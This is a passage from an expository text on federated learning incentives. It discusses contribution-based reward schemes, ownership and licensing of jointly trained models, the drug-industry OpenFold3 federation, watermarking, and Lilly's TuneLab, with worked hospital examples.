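They measured fairness by the correlation between clients' accuracy when training alone and their accuracy in the federation. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) similarly defines fairness as the correlation between contributions and rewards. On a scale from −100 to 100, the method scored between 84 and 100 with β = 1, while federated averaging scored between −46 and 99. But a high correlation doesn't show that clients who contribute more get much better models. If three clients contribute 1, 2 and 10 and receive models with 90.1%,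 90.2% and 91.0% accuracy, the correlation is perfect, yet the third client contributed ten times as much as the first for a model less than one percentage point more accurate.

### Grading in every round

In ordinary federated learning, a coordinator can't just train normally and lower the quality of the weaker clients' models at the end, because it sends out the current shared model at the start of every round. A client that gets a poor model after round 500 can use the copy it received at the start of that round.

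Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, make this criticism of a suggestion by Karimireddy and colleagues to add noise to finished models. Their own method, IAFL, gives each client a separate version of the model throughout training:

1. The coordinator measures client i's contribution, pᵢ, for example as the share of rounds in which it takes part.
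2. It divides pᵢ by a ceiling announced in advance, and raises the result to the power 1 − κ. This gives the client's reward rate, which cannot exceed 1.
3. It picks that share of the other clients at random, averages their updates with client i's own, and sends the result to client i.
4. Client i adds this average to its own version of the model and trains again.

Suppose 21 hospitals take part, the ceiling is 1, and one hospital's contribution is 0.25. With κ = 0, that hospital gets the updates of 5 of the other 20 hospitals. With κ = 0.5, it gets the updates of 10, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. With κ = 1, it gets all 20.

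The fixed ceiling prevents an equilibrium in which clients contribute too little. Suppose the coordinator instead compared each client with the largest contributor, and ten hospitals with A's costs labelled only a thousand records each. All ten would tie as the largest contributor and get the full model, and none would gain by labelling more, so the group would collect only as much data as A would have collected alone. The ρ rule and the sparse-update method have the same weakness, since both compare clients with the best one. However, clients have no reason to contribute more than the fixed ceiling.

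#### How every client can eventually get the best model

Giving clients separate versions of the model also causes a problem for strong clients, because weak clients compute their updates from poor models and those updates go into everyone else's average. Wu and colleagues find that if even one client contributes less than the maximum, their proof no longer guarantees that any client reaches the best possible model.

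Their solution is to give each client, with a small probability q in every round, a complete reference model trained on a large share of the updates. They prove that all clients then approach the best model as training continues, if the reward rates do not fall too quickly. The proof assumes that the loss function has a single lowest point, which is generally not true for neural networks. Strong clients still benefit because they have better models until the others catch up, and a client that leaves early misses out on the best model.

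A free rider could exploit this by saving the reference model when it receives one and ignoring later updates. With q = 0.01, a client has a 63% chance of receiving the reference model at least once in the last 100 rounds. Wu and colleagues observe that a free rider's model then gets worse again because the later updates are poor, but this only happens if the free rider applies them. A lower q makes a free rider less likely to receive the reference model, but the remaining clients also wait longer for a good model. The method therefore works best when an up-to-date model matters, as in fraud detection.

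#### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues simulated 50 clients in 29 combinations of datasets and ways of dividing the data. The datasets included digits, clothing, house numbers, photographs and film reviews. They compared IAFL with the sparse-update method, two methods that adapt a shared model to each client, and a ranking method from *Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Kong, Li and Zhou, 2022). In the ranking method, the coordinator tests every client's model and combines each one only with those that performed worse. The best client therefore gets a model that draws on everyone's work, while no other client benefits from its data.

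In 24 of the 29 settings, IAFL had the highest or tied for the highest share of clients whose model was at least as accurate as one they could train alone. That share was 100% in 17 of those 24. In about half of the settings, IAFL also had the highest correlation between the accuracy clients reached alone and their final accuracy. In the hardest setting, where each client had photographs from only three of the ten classes, 46% of clients did at least as well with IAFL as alone, compared with 2% or fewer under the other methods.

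A further test used participation as the contribution, ranging from about half the rounds to all of them.

| Method | Correlation with contribution | Clients at least as accurate as alone | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, then local training | 0.06 | 28% | 12% |
| Sparse updates | 0.90 | 0% | 6% |
| Ranking | −0.74 | 94% | 24% |
| IAFL | 0.94 | 100% | 44% |

The sparse-update row shows that a correlation between participation and model quality is not enough to make joining worthwhile. Clients that took part more often got better models, but every client would have been better off training alone.

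More sharing helps weak clients a lot. In a test on photographs from a hundred classes, raising κ from 0 to 0.8 increased the accuracy of a client with a reward rate of about 0.09 from 4.6% to 19.2%. The correlation between contributions and accuracy fell only from 0.93 to 0.84. If this held elsewhere, a designer could share generously and still reward contributions, but the correlation doesn't measure whether the remaining differences in accuracy between clients are large enough to change what they do.

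In practice, neither IAFL nor the sparse-update method works with ordinary secure aggregation, because the coordinator has to compare individual updates or combine different sets of them for different clients.

### Later variants

Several later methods change either the score or the way the coordinator weakens the model. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the approach of Sim and colleagues but measures what a client adds in relative rather than absolute terms. It proves versions of the same fairness and participation conditions, but clients get different models than they would under the original method. Two rules can therefore both count as fair and still give C models of different quality, so the hospitals would have to negotiate which one to use.

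FedSAC gives weaker clients a smaller part of the network. According to *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025), FedSAC requires knowing in advance how well each client would do alone, which may be unrealistic. The paper also warns that good data may still have too little influence when they come from an unusual population, which is C's problem.

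There is still little evidence from realistic applications. Most of the contribution-based methods compared in the survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026) used standard collections of digits and photographs. One exception, ShapFed-WA, also used chest X-rays and images of skin conditions. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) found 26 papers on matching rewards to contributions, but only one ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application. None of the results above shows that a real hospital or bank contributed more because it wanted a better model.

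### Giving a hospital's patients a worse model on purpose

When a coordinator gives a hospital a worse model, its patients bear the consequences, though they had no say in how much data the hospital contributed. Taik and colleagues argue that research on fairness often treats the client as the only party that matters, even though a client may be a hospital with patients, doctors and administrators.

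Accuracy shaping avoids handing out worse models only if every client is able to respond to the threat of receiving one. Suppose hospital B loses a specialist and can label seven thousand records instead of nine thousand. Under the rule, it gets a model worth 88 instead of the full model, which is worth 95.7. The coordinator withholds 7.7 from B's patients, and nobody gains from it. With the ρ rule, sparse updates and IAFL, the coordinator hands out worse models as part of normal operation.

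A better reply is that B's patients are still better off than if B had stayed out, since a model trained only on its seven thousand records would be worth 85.7. Also, if the coordinator always gave everyone the full model, B might label nothing, which would make the full model worse for everyone. These are good reasons to allow some grading, as long as every client ends up with a better model than it could train alone. They don't justify withholding more than is needed to change what clients do.

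A minimum quality would help, and Xu and colleagues give a formula for the β that guarantees every client a chosen share of the update. With ten clients, the average score is 0.1, and guaranteeing a client with that score half of the update's entries takes a β of about 5.5. They tested values only up to 2, so a designer who wants a firm minimum would have to use untested settings.

For medical models, restricting access by date seems safer than lowering quality. Each hospital keeps the last version it helped to train, and only those that contribute this year get the new one. The coordinator doesn't have to make any model worse, and there are only a few versions to check. Under IAFL, twenty hospitals would have twenty different models, and someone would have to validate each one before doctors could rely on it. Waiting a year is a weak penalty if the model improves slowly, as one that reads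 scans might, but it could be a strong penalty for a bank that uses the model to detect fraud, because fraudsters change their methods.

### Clients that pass their models on

The coordinator can copy models for free, but so can clients. With ρ = 1, C has a model worth 73 and A has one worth 90. A could sell C a copy for €10,000, and both would gain. If hospitals expect such deals, they lose less by contributing less, so the reward scheme gives them much less incentive to contribute. *FWeb3* (2026), which proposes a system for federations that anyone can join, lists model theft and unauthorised reuse of updates among the things that distort rewards.

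Clients can also combine weak models into a better one. In IAFL, two hospitals that each receive a random half of the others' updates would together have about three quarters of them. Sim and colleagues' scheme adds separate noise for each client, so averaging two clients' models would cancel some of the noise. Sparse updates are harder to exploit this way because, within a round, a weaker client receives only entries that a stronger one also receives, so pooling them adds nothing to what the stronger client has.

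Rivals such as banks have less reason to share copies of their models with each other, unless they can sell a copy for more than they would lose by strengthening a competitor. Hospitals are more likely to share informally, for instance when a researcher changes jobs. A contract can forbid sharing, and the coordinator can mark each copy to trace leaks. These measures wouldn't stop a determined client, but together they should be enough for a federation of twenty named institutions. In an open federation with anonymous clients, the coordinator can't rely on these measures and would do better to keep the model and provide only predictions.

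### Clients with poor data fall further behind

A hospital with few patients contributes little, gets a weak model, and then computes its next update from that model. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, call this a "rich get richer" effect and note that it discourages clients with fewer resources from taking part. Their method first estimates each client's contribution over some rounds, then gives rewards that reflect contributions but become more equal over time. They tested it on clients whose data keep arriving during training and found it fairer than existing methods, while roughly matching them on equality.

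Wu and colleagues offer a similar compromise in IAFL, where a small q favours clients that contribute more and a larger q favours equal treatment. They recommend guidelines to help the coordinator and clients choose q together. Small clients may have little bargaining power in that discussion, especially if large ones can threaten to leave.

Grading clients on what they can control would help more. A rural hospital cannot find another thousand patients, so giving it a worse model for having few scans will not produce more data. But it can choose to take part in every round and use all its records. Wu and colleagues let the federation choose its own measure, and their test with participation rates shows that such a measure can work. The coordinator would still need a way to check that a hospital had used all its records.

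Accuracy shaping already partly does this, because it starts from what each client would have collected alone. B spent €36,000 labelling the 9,000 records it needed to get the full model, while A spent only €16,000 labelling the 16,000 it needed. A may still think it unfair that it needed more records.

*Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026) adds the option of buying a model instead of taking part in training, and the buyers' payments help to reward the clients who train. A bank with little fraud data could sensibly buy the model, but a poor rural hospital probably couldn't afford it unless a health ministry or a charity paid.

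## Paying with ownership of the model

When a federation sells its model to hospitals that did not train it, someone must have the right to sell, and the members have to decide who gets the money. Giving every member a copy does not settle either point. Hospital C may use the shared model on its own patients and still have no right to license it to a software company, and no claim on the income if Hospitals A and B license it.

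### The rights that ownership can contain

Owning a model can mean having any of at least seven rights, which a contract can grant separately. The weights in the first row are the model's parameters.

| Right | What hospital C could do with it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Keep the model on its own computers | C can copy or leak it |
| Using the model | Run it on C's patients | The contract may allow research only |
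| Fine-tuning | Train it further on C's own scans | A and B may claim the improved version |
| Licensing | Let a software company use it | C can undercut A and B |
| A share of revenue | Receive part of what licensees pay | It is worth nothing if nobody pays |
| A vote | Help decide on licences, new members and retraining | C may never be able to change a result |
| Withdrawal | Leave, and stop the others from using its data | Training already done is hard to undo |

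Clients want different items on this list. A drug company mainly wants the first three, because it earns its money from drugs. A hospital with no engineers may get more from a share of the revenue than from model weights it can't run.

Licensing is the hardest right to give to everyone. If A, B and C may each license the model alone, a software company can ask all three for a price. Another copy costs the hospitals nothing, so they will undercut one another until the fee is close to zero. They can expect the €90,000 fee in the earlier example only if they sell together. A contract that only calls them joint owners doesn't ensure this, because the default rules for co-owners vary. In the United States, for example, the co-owner of a patent can normally license it without asking the others or sharing the income, while in the UK a co-owner needs the others' consent. Patent rules may not even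 apply to a list of weights, so the contract should state who may license what.

They also need to separate what each of them brings from what they make together. Lawyers call the first background rights and the second foreground rights. C's scans, its labels and any model it trained before joining are background, and C normally keeps them. The shared weights are foreground. The two are hard to separate completely, because training computes the weights from everyone's background, and an attacker can sometimes recover traces of the data from them.

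### Five drug companies and OpenFold3

The best current example of clients owning what they train is in the drug industry. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* describes nine drug companies that train models together using the Berlin company's software. In the first project, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda improved OpenFold3, a model that predicts how a protein and another molecule fit together. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so chemists want to know the fit before they make the molecule.

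The main public archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or experimental drug. The five companies had 20,167 suitable structures of their own, which roughly tripled the supply.

They could build on OpenFold3 because of its licence. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* explains that researchers led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University reconstructed Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3, which companies may not use, and allowed commercial use of their version. When a federation starts from somebody else's model, that model's licence limits what the federation can own.

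#### What the companies got

Each company held back some structures for testing, 1,056 in all. The results below come from Apheris and from *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase (网易) that draws on a Nature news report of 14 September 2026. The middle column gives the share of structures where the model predicted the contact area between protein and drug well. The last column gives the share where it placed the drug within 2 ångströms, about the width of an atom, of its true position.

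| Model | Contact area predicted well | Drug in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the project | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2, the best public model tested | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| The companies' model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

These gains are much larger than MELLODDY's, although the model still misplaces the drug more than half the time. NetEase attributes the difference to a stronger starting model, more mature engineering and better federated algorithms. Public models place more than 75% of molecules correctly on a popular public benchmark, so the private structures were a much harder test.

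The comparison looks reasonably careful. Each company chose test structures unlikely to appear in another company's training data. The team also trained a control model on recent public structures but no private ones, and it did clearly worse, so newer public data cannot explain the gain. The chief executive of Boltz, the company behind Boltz-2, found the result plausible because Boltz had seen clear improvements in its own work with drug companies' private data. But this is an outsider's opinion of the organiser's figures, not a replication of the test. 网易 also points out that the team had not tested the model on public benchmarks or against the newest systems.

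For a company deciding whether to join, the relevant comparison is with OpenFold3 fine-tuned on its own structures, which it could have without joining, rather than with Boltz-2. Apheris reports that the shared model beat all of these single-company models, as the participation condition requires, but its overview does not give the margins. If Johnson & Johnson's own model had scored 51%, for example, the company would have gained very little from the project.

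#### Equal rights or rights scaled to data?

According to Apheris, the participating members own the weights, each of them receives the model, and the contract separates background rights from foreground rights. Apheris does not mention a larger share for companies with more data, so the rights appear to be equal, though the contract could still contain unequal terms on costs or licensing.

In Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, the five companies also had equal computing power, with each using 16 of the project's 80 high-end graphics processors for close to a month. All five had to finish a round before the next could begin. The engineers chose this partly so that every company would contribute equally and a faster one would not pull the model towards its own data. The companies could still have different amounts of data. In the same number of training steps,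 a company with 3,000 structures goes through its collection twice as often as one with 6,000.

The companies' contributions may have been close in size. Before training, Apheris' chief executive told Science News to expect 4,000 to 8,000 structures from each company. The final total averages 4,033 per company. If every company had supplied at least 4,000, none could have supplied more than 4,167, so either they contributed almost the same amount or some fell short of the forecast. Similar contributions make equal ownership easy to accept. But the number of structures doesn't measure their value, and a company with rare protein targets might have deserved more.

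Equal rights also work well here because each company uses the model on its own drugs, so they have no income to divide. A large company with a hundred research programmes will probably benefit more from the same weights than a small one with ten, but neither has to pay the other for the difference.

Waiting for every company can delay or stop training. Each company sent back an update of about 2 gigabytes every few minutes, and if one took 24 seconds longer than the rest each round, the delay added up to 40 minutes over 100 rounds. A company whose computers failed would have stopped the whole run, so each member had something close to a veto, whatever the contract said about votes. Apheris limited the risk by admitting only companies that had finished their security checks and set up their computers. Any others would wait for the next training cycle.

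#### Who is left out

Owning a model is also worth more when others don't have it. Human Progress' *Drug Firms Are Building Their Own Version of AlphaFold*, which quotes a 2025 report in Nature, says there were no plans to offer the model beyond the member companies. It named Sanofi and Boehringer Ingelheim as members, but neither was among the five companies that trained the model. A member receives only the models it helps to train, so membership alone doesn't give it access. This rule excludes free riders that take no part in training, without anyone having to calculate a contribution score.

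The second project, AISB Bind, shows how complicated the rights can become. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson will train a model that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to its target. AstraZeneca did not help train the first model, and Astex and Takeda, which did, are not in the second project. If the four started from the first model's weights, those weights would be background to the new project. AstraZeneca would then need permission from all five owners, including Astex and Takeda, which would get nothing from the new model. Starting again from the public OpenFold3 would avoid the negotiation but lose the first model's gain in accuracy.

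Equal shares may be harder to defend this time. Apheris lists three kinds of data for AISB Bind: structures, measurements of binding strength, and results from mass screening of molecules. One careful measurement can be worth hundreds of screening results, so the companies can't compare their contributions by the number of data points alone.

### Turning contribution scores into shares

If clients want unequal shares, the coordinator can base them on a contribution score. *2CP* (Cai, Rueckert and Passerat-Palmbach, 2020) proposes two ways to do this on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. The shares divide the model or the income from it. They carry no voting rights, and the tokens used to count them have no financial value of their own.

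In the version for a single organiser, someone called Alice has good test data but too little to train on. The others train, and Alice scores them:

1. Alice puts a starting model on a file network and records its address on the blockchain.
2. In each round, every trainer improves the current model on its own data and records the address of the result.
3. Every trainer downloads all the results and averages them, so there is no central server to trust.
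4. Alice measures how much each trainer's result improved on the model it started from, and issues tokens to match.

If L is the error on Alice's test data, Mᵢ is the shared model at the start of round i, and Mᵢ₊₁ᴬ is trainer A's improved version of it, A's score is

C(A) = Σᵢ [L(Mᵢ) − L(Mᵢ₊₁ᴬ)]

A trainer with 30% of the tokens owns 30% of the model. The calculation takes one test per trainer per round, which requires far less computation than a Shapley value.

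The saving reduces the share that clients like C receive. The score measures each trainer's improvement in a round separately, so A and B each get full credit for supplying the same thing. Suppose one round did all the training and Alice measured value by the licence fee. A, B and C would score 60, 60 and 30, the values of their separate models, and would own 40%, 40% and 20%. By Shapley value, C would own 29%.

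#### When nobody has a neutral test set

A group of equals may not have someone in Alice's role. Cai and colleagues assume that members can't be trusted to set test data aside, since they would score better by secretly training on it. In their second version, each member therefore tests a model trained by all the others. With three hospitals, A tests a model from B and C, B tests one from A and C, and C tests one from A and B. All three also train the model they will use. Each hospital's score is its total from the two test models it helped to train. Ten companies would have to train ten test models in addition to the one they use.

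They tried both versions on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, with five rounds of training. When between two and seven clients had equal, randomly chosen shares of the digits, they earned nearly equal numbers of tokens. When six clients had data in the ratio 6:5:4:3:2:1, the number of tokens each earned followed the amount of data it had. The two versions gave very similar results, which is encouraging because the second didn't use Alice's test data.

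The second version failed when clients had bad labels. Cai and colleagues replaced a different share of each client's labels with random ones. In Alice's tests, clients with more bad labels earned fewer tokens. But when the members judged one another, clients with moderately bad labels earned more than clients with perfect ones, and where bad labels were common, the client with 20% random labels did best. Only clients with more than half their labels replaced dropped quickly to zero. This is probably because the bad labels had skewed the shared model, so a client with good data seemed to make it worse by correcting it.

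This is a serious weakness in a scheme that gives out ownership. The blockchain makes it hard to change the record of who submitted what, but it cannot verify that the labels were right, and wrong shares are harder to correct on a blockchain than in a spreadsheet. Cai and colleagues recommend combining the method with a rule that discards harmful updates. That could hurt hospitals with unusual patients, because their updates also look different from the rest.

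The blockchain design has a more basic problem. Trainers download one another's updates in full, which rules out secure aggregation. Unless they encrypt the files, anyone who finds an address can copy the model, even though the hospitals have an exact record of who owns it.

### Dividing licence income

Suppose ten software companies each license the three hospitals' model for €90,000 a year, or €900,000 in total. The hospitals' Shapley values of 32, 32 and 26 add up to 90, so A and B each get 32/90 of the money, or €320,000, and C gets 26/90, or €260,000.

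The hospitals should agree whether to deduct costs before dividing the income. If A spends €90,000 answering the licensees' questions and fixing faults, the hospitals might repay A and divide the remaining €810,000 into €288,000, €288,000 and €234,000. If they divide the full income instead, A bears the whole cost and keeps €230,000, less than C. They should also decide how often to recalculate the shares. Nobody has a reason to add new data if the shares are fixed, but recalculating every year exposes them to noise in the scores each time. An error of 13 percentage points, which Geimer and colleagues found for some clients, would shift €117,000 of the €900,000 income.

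Votes are harder to divide than money. Suppose each hospital votes in proportion to its revenue, so A and B have 35.6% of the votes each and C has 28.9%. If decisions need a simple majority, any two hospitals can pass one, so C has as much power as the others. If decisions need two thirds, A and B can pass one together (71.1%), but C and only one of them cannot (64.4%). A and B can then each block any decision, and C's vote never matters. One vote per hospital, with unanimity for selling the model or admitting a rival, would be easier to understand.

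#### A fourth hospital joins late

After two years, hospital D wants to join. It has rare cases much like C's and no common ones. With D's data, the model would perform better on rare cases and the licence income would rise from €900,000 to €1 million.

Reading rare cases brought in €240,000 of the original income. D's data would have been enough to earn that without C's, and with both the amount rises to €340,000. The table compares three ways to pay D, in thousands of euros a year.

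| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before D joins | 320 | 320 | 260 | – |
| New Shapley values, as if D had been there from the start | 320 | 320 | 190 | 170 |
| D gets everything it adds | 320 | 320 | 260 | 100 |
| D gets 80% of what it adds | 327 | 327 | 266 | 80 |

Recalculating everyone's Shapley value splits the €340,000 equally between C and D, and gives C another €20,000 for its common cases. C loses €70,000 a year because D now has the data that only C had before. If new members need C's approval, C will refuse to admit D, even though the federation as a whole would be better off with D.

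Paying D what it adds avoids this, because nobody loses. But A, B and C don't gain either, and they would have to rewrite contracts and connect a new site, so the deal in the last row is the most likely to be signed. D can fairly complain that its rare cases are as good as C's but it earns a third as much for them. C can reply that it took part when nobody knew whether the model would sell. D could instead try to sell its own model, but that model would compete with one that also reads common cases.

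In the 2CP scheme, D would probably do worse still. In the digit tests, trainers earned almost all their tokens in the first few rounds, while the model was still improving fast. A client that joined later could earn little, however good its data. In the version without an Alice, it couldn't join at all, because the members have to be fixed before training.

The drug companies avoided the problem by all joining early. Fierce Biotech's *BMS and Takeda dive into AI data pool* reports that the OpenFold3 project began in March 2025 with AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson. The other three joined before the training, as Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) announced that October. The founders had probably spent more time planning, but they had not yet trained a model whose ownership the newcomers could dilute.

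### Proving who trained a model

A right to license income is of little use if a company can copy the weights and deny where they came from. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an owner trains into a model to recognise copies later.

FedIPR, which Li, Fan and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets every client in a federation add its own watermark to the model. It uses two kinds. For the first, a client such as a hospital trains the model to give agreed wrong answers to a few secret, odd-looking images. The hospital can then test a suspect product by sending it those images, without seeing the model's parameters. For the second, the hospital hides a secret string of bits in the signs of certain parameters, and it needs access to the parameters to read the string.

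There is limited room for hidden bits. If K clients each want to hide N bits in M parameters, Li and colleagues prove that a solution exists in which all of them can be read perfectly, as long as K × N is no more than M. Twenty hospitals with 50 bits each would just fit into 1,000 parameters. With forty hospitals, the guarantee drops to

(KN + M) / (2KN) = (2,000 + 1,000) / 4,000 = 75%

of the bits. Guessing would get half of them right, so a hospital that recovers 38 of its 50 bits still has good evidence, since this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. In their experiments, the watermarks survived both further training and the removal of some of the model's parameters.

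Watermarks have done worse in broader tests outside federated learning. In *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) attacked a range of published watermarks in image models and found that none was robust in practice. Some of the successful attacks trained a new model to imitate the old one, which an infringer might do anyway. A watermark may still catch a careless thief, but relying on it to stop a determined one would be unwise.

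A watermark is also evidence only that a hospital took part in training, not that its data were any good or that it owns 29% of the result. A client that trained on almost nothing but its secret images might have a mark as convincing as C's. If every client adds its mark to the same shared model, the marks don't reveal which client leaked it. To trace a leak, the coordinator has to give each client a slightly different copy, as a later scheme called FedTracker does, and then check whose fingerprint is in the leaked one.

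### Who owns improvements

If C fine-tunes the shared model on new scans, the improved version contains C's work and everyone else's. The law firm Goodwin discusses such cases in *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026), with Eli Lilly's TuneLab as its example. It says there are "no established answers" yet about who owns improvements that come from partners' use of a model, or what rights a partner keeps if its influence on the model can be traced.

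The contract therefore has to supply one. If C must hand every improvement back to A and B, it has less reason to make any, and a drug company would worry that the improved weights reveal what it is working on. If C owns its version outright, it can take a model that three hospitals built, add a month of work and sell the result in competition with A and B. A sensible compromise is to let each client keep and use what it fine-tunes on its own data, but require the group's consent to sell it. The group would own whatever joint training rounds produce. MELLODDY built a similar division into the network itself, with a common trunk and private heads.

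The AISB Network allows at least the first part of this. In October 2026, Apheris introduced software that lets members test the shared models and customise them further for their own research. This right probably matters more to a drug company than any share of licence income, because the company can adapt the weights to a protein its chemists are studying now.

A model's uses can change, as well as its owners. The five companies trained their model on proteins with small drug molecules, but according to 网易 it also became much better at predicting how proteins fit together. On 443 protein-protein structures, the share of good predictions rose to 62.6%, against about 40% for a public reference model. The improvement could help with antibody drugs. A contract that allowed members to use the model only for small molecules might have looked sufficient beforehand, but it would have left them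 arguing over this additional use.

Goodwin observes that the most valuable rights often lie in the drug candidates and targets that companies find with a model, rather than in its weights. If AbbVie used the shared weights to find a successful drug, even a 1% claim by each partner could be worth more than the model cost to build. Such claims would also make AbbVie reluctant to use the model for anything promising. Most companies would presumably prefer to give up claims on each other's drugs in order to keep full rights to their own, and they should agree to this in writing before anyone finds a drug.

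### What a leaver keeps

A client that leaves cannot take its contribution with it. Goodwin warns that the effect of a company's data on a trained model persists even if the contract requires the other side to delete the original files. In federated learning, the other side may have no files to delete. The only sure way to remove one drug company's influence from the OpenFold3 model would be for the other four to retrain it, using 64 processors for up to a month on the project's original terms.

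A client that leaves also has a copy of the weights, and nobody can easily check whether it has deleted them. The simplest rule is to set access by date, as in the previous section, and to let the client use its last version for its own purposes but not license it.

The hospitals need a separate rule for income. Suppose C leaves and the software companies keep paying €900,000 for the existing model. If leavers lose their share, A and B gain €130,000 a year each, which gives them a good reason to push C out once training is over. If leavers keep their share for ever, C can collect €260,000 a year without labelling another scan. The hospitals could instead pay C €260,000 in the first year, €130,000 in the second, €65,000 in the third and nothing after that. How fast the payments should fall depends on how quickly the model goes out of date without new data from C.

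#### Modules that an owner can take back

A model's technical design can make it easier for a data owner to leave. FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released in 2025, keeps each owner's contribution in a separate module, called an expert. Each owner trains an expert beside a frozen copy of the same public model. Because they all train against the same frozen part, the experts work together afterwards without joint training. A small component called a router sets how much each expert influences the processing of a piece of text. To withdraw an owner's data, the operator deletes that owner's expert and the matching entry in the router, without retraining the rest.

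Unlike the usual training rounds, this procedure lets owners train at different times. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues tested it on 31 tasks with models of up to 37 billion parameters. Adding the modules improved on the public model by an average of 41% in relative terms, and the combined model beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by about 10%. They built the private collections from public data, in areas such as news and academic writing, so the test shows that the method works but not that rival publishers would agree to use it.

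Removable modules would change the bargaining between the three hospitals. C could threaten to remove its module, which would reduce the licence income from €900,000 to €660,000. But A and B could also threaten to remove it. Without C, they would get €330,000 each if C did not sell a competing model, €10,000 more than they get with C under the Shapley split. They would therefore want to cut C's payment to at most €240,000, the amount its module adds. If nobody can remove C's influence from the weights, A and B can't make this comparison as easily.

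Removal also works only on copies that the federation controls. If ten software companies have already downloaded the full model, deleting C's module from the hospitals' version doesn't change their copies. The licences would have to require each company to replace its copy with the new version, and someone would have to check that it did.

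## Paying with the model's predictions

A federation can keep the model's weights and give clients only predictions, so it has no copies to recall. For example, a hospital sends in a scan and receives a prediction, but never owns the model. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. The coordinator can reward clients that contribute more by offering them more predictions or charging them less for each one.

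### Who holds the model and who sees the question

Clients can get predictions from a model they don't own in three main ways. In a hosted service, one party runs the model and clients send it their inputs. With a licensed local copy, the client runs the model on its own computers under a contract that limits how it may use the model. In joint prediction, several owners keep separate models and combine the models' predictions for each input.

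| | Hosted service | Licensed local copy | Joint prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The host | The client | Each owner, or encrypted pieces spread among the owners |
| Who can see the query? | Usually the host | Only the client | Only the client, if the encryption holds |
| How does access end? | The host switches it off | The licence ends and the client has to delete its copy | An owner stops taking part |

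The hosted service gives the coordinator the most control. If hospital C stops contributing, the coordinator can close its account the same day, without checking whether C has deleted anything. A local copy is better for a client that wants to keep its queries secret, but Goodwin warns that direct access makes it easier to probe a model for its training data and design.

A client that never holds the model also can't inspect how the host trained it. If the host used data it had no right to use, a drug company's later decisions and regulatory filings could be at risk. Goodwin therefore counts warranties about training data among the most important terms in a licence.

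### Lilly TuneLab

The largest current example is TuneLab, which the drug company Eli Lilly launched in September 2025. It lets biotechs, mostly small companies, use models that Lilly trained on its own laboratory results. In return, the biotechs help train the models through federated learning. Lilly estimates that the laboratory results cost more than $1 billion to produce, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform*.

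TuneLab has grown quickly. *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* (Buntz, 2025) reported that about a dozen startups had joined at launch, and Bio-IT World reported more than 75 partners in June 2026. Benchling (2026), whose software biotechs use to record their experiments, announced that Lilly was extending TuneLab's reach to Benchling's 1,300 biotech customers, who could apply to join but are not counted as partners.

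#### What partners get and what they give

Companies can reach TuneLab through several software suppliers. The most detailed public terms are in *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026), which one of these suppliers, Revvity Signals, published for its customers.

| A partner receives | A partner provides |
|---|---|
| Predictions about small molecules, such as how well they dissolve and whether they may harm the heart | At least 1,000 experimental results a year, for example 200 molecules with five tests each |
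| Predictions about antibodies, such as how stable and how viscous they are | For antibody companies, at least one kind of test on 125 antibody sequences a year |
| A free starter pack of tokens to spend on predictions, with more for sale | The protocols for its experiments |
| Up to five free licences for each of three software products, for one year | A signed agreement with Lilly, which has to approve every applicant |

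The results stay in the partner's own area of Revvity's cloud, where they are used to retrain the models. The updated models then go to a "federation partner", an outside AI company that Lilly selects. This company combines the updates from all participants, checks the new model and sends it back to them.

The models are in the same private area, so a company's queries don't have to leave it. This makes TuneLab something between a hosted service and a local copy. At launch, biotechs ran the models on their own infrastructure. In the current version, TuneLab 2.0, Tamarind Bio runs predictions in a private area for each member, and Rhino Federated Computing still operates the training.

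MELLODDY's researchers could usually tell from one company's update whether it had trained on a particular molecule. TuneLab's federation partner receives each company's update. Lilly and the other members see only the combined model, which makes such an attack much harder but doesn't rule it out. Revvity Signals therefore goes too far in calling it impossible for Lilly or other participants to learn about a company's training data.

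#### Who owns the improved models?

Partners get access, but nothing in Revvity's terms gives them a share of the models. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* describes the access as free, "with no intellectual property requirements", which suggests that Lilly does not ask for rights to a partner's drugs. That phrase does not establish who owns a model that 75 companies have improved. Presumably each partner's agreement with Lilly does, since Goodwin found that the law does not clearly determine ownership.

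That may not matter much to a small biotech with no plans to sell solubility models. It wants to know whether a molecule will dissolve before paying a laboratory to make it. It should care more about whether it can keep using old predictions after it leaves, for instance in a patent application or a submission to a regulator.

#### Is it a good trade?

Contributing results costs little for a company that already runs the tests. Old results count as well as new ones, so a biotech with 5,000 suitable results in its archive could probably meet the minimum for five years without another experiment. A company that had to order 1,000 tests a year just to meet the minimum, at a hypothetical €50 each, would spend €50,000 a year to get the predictions.

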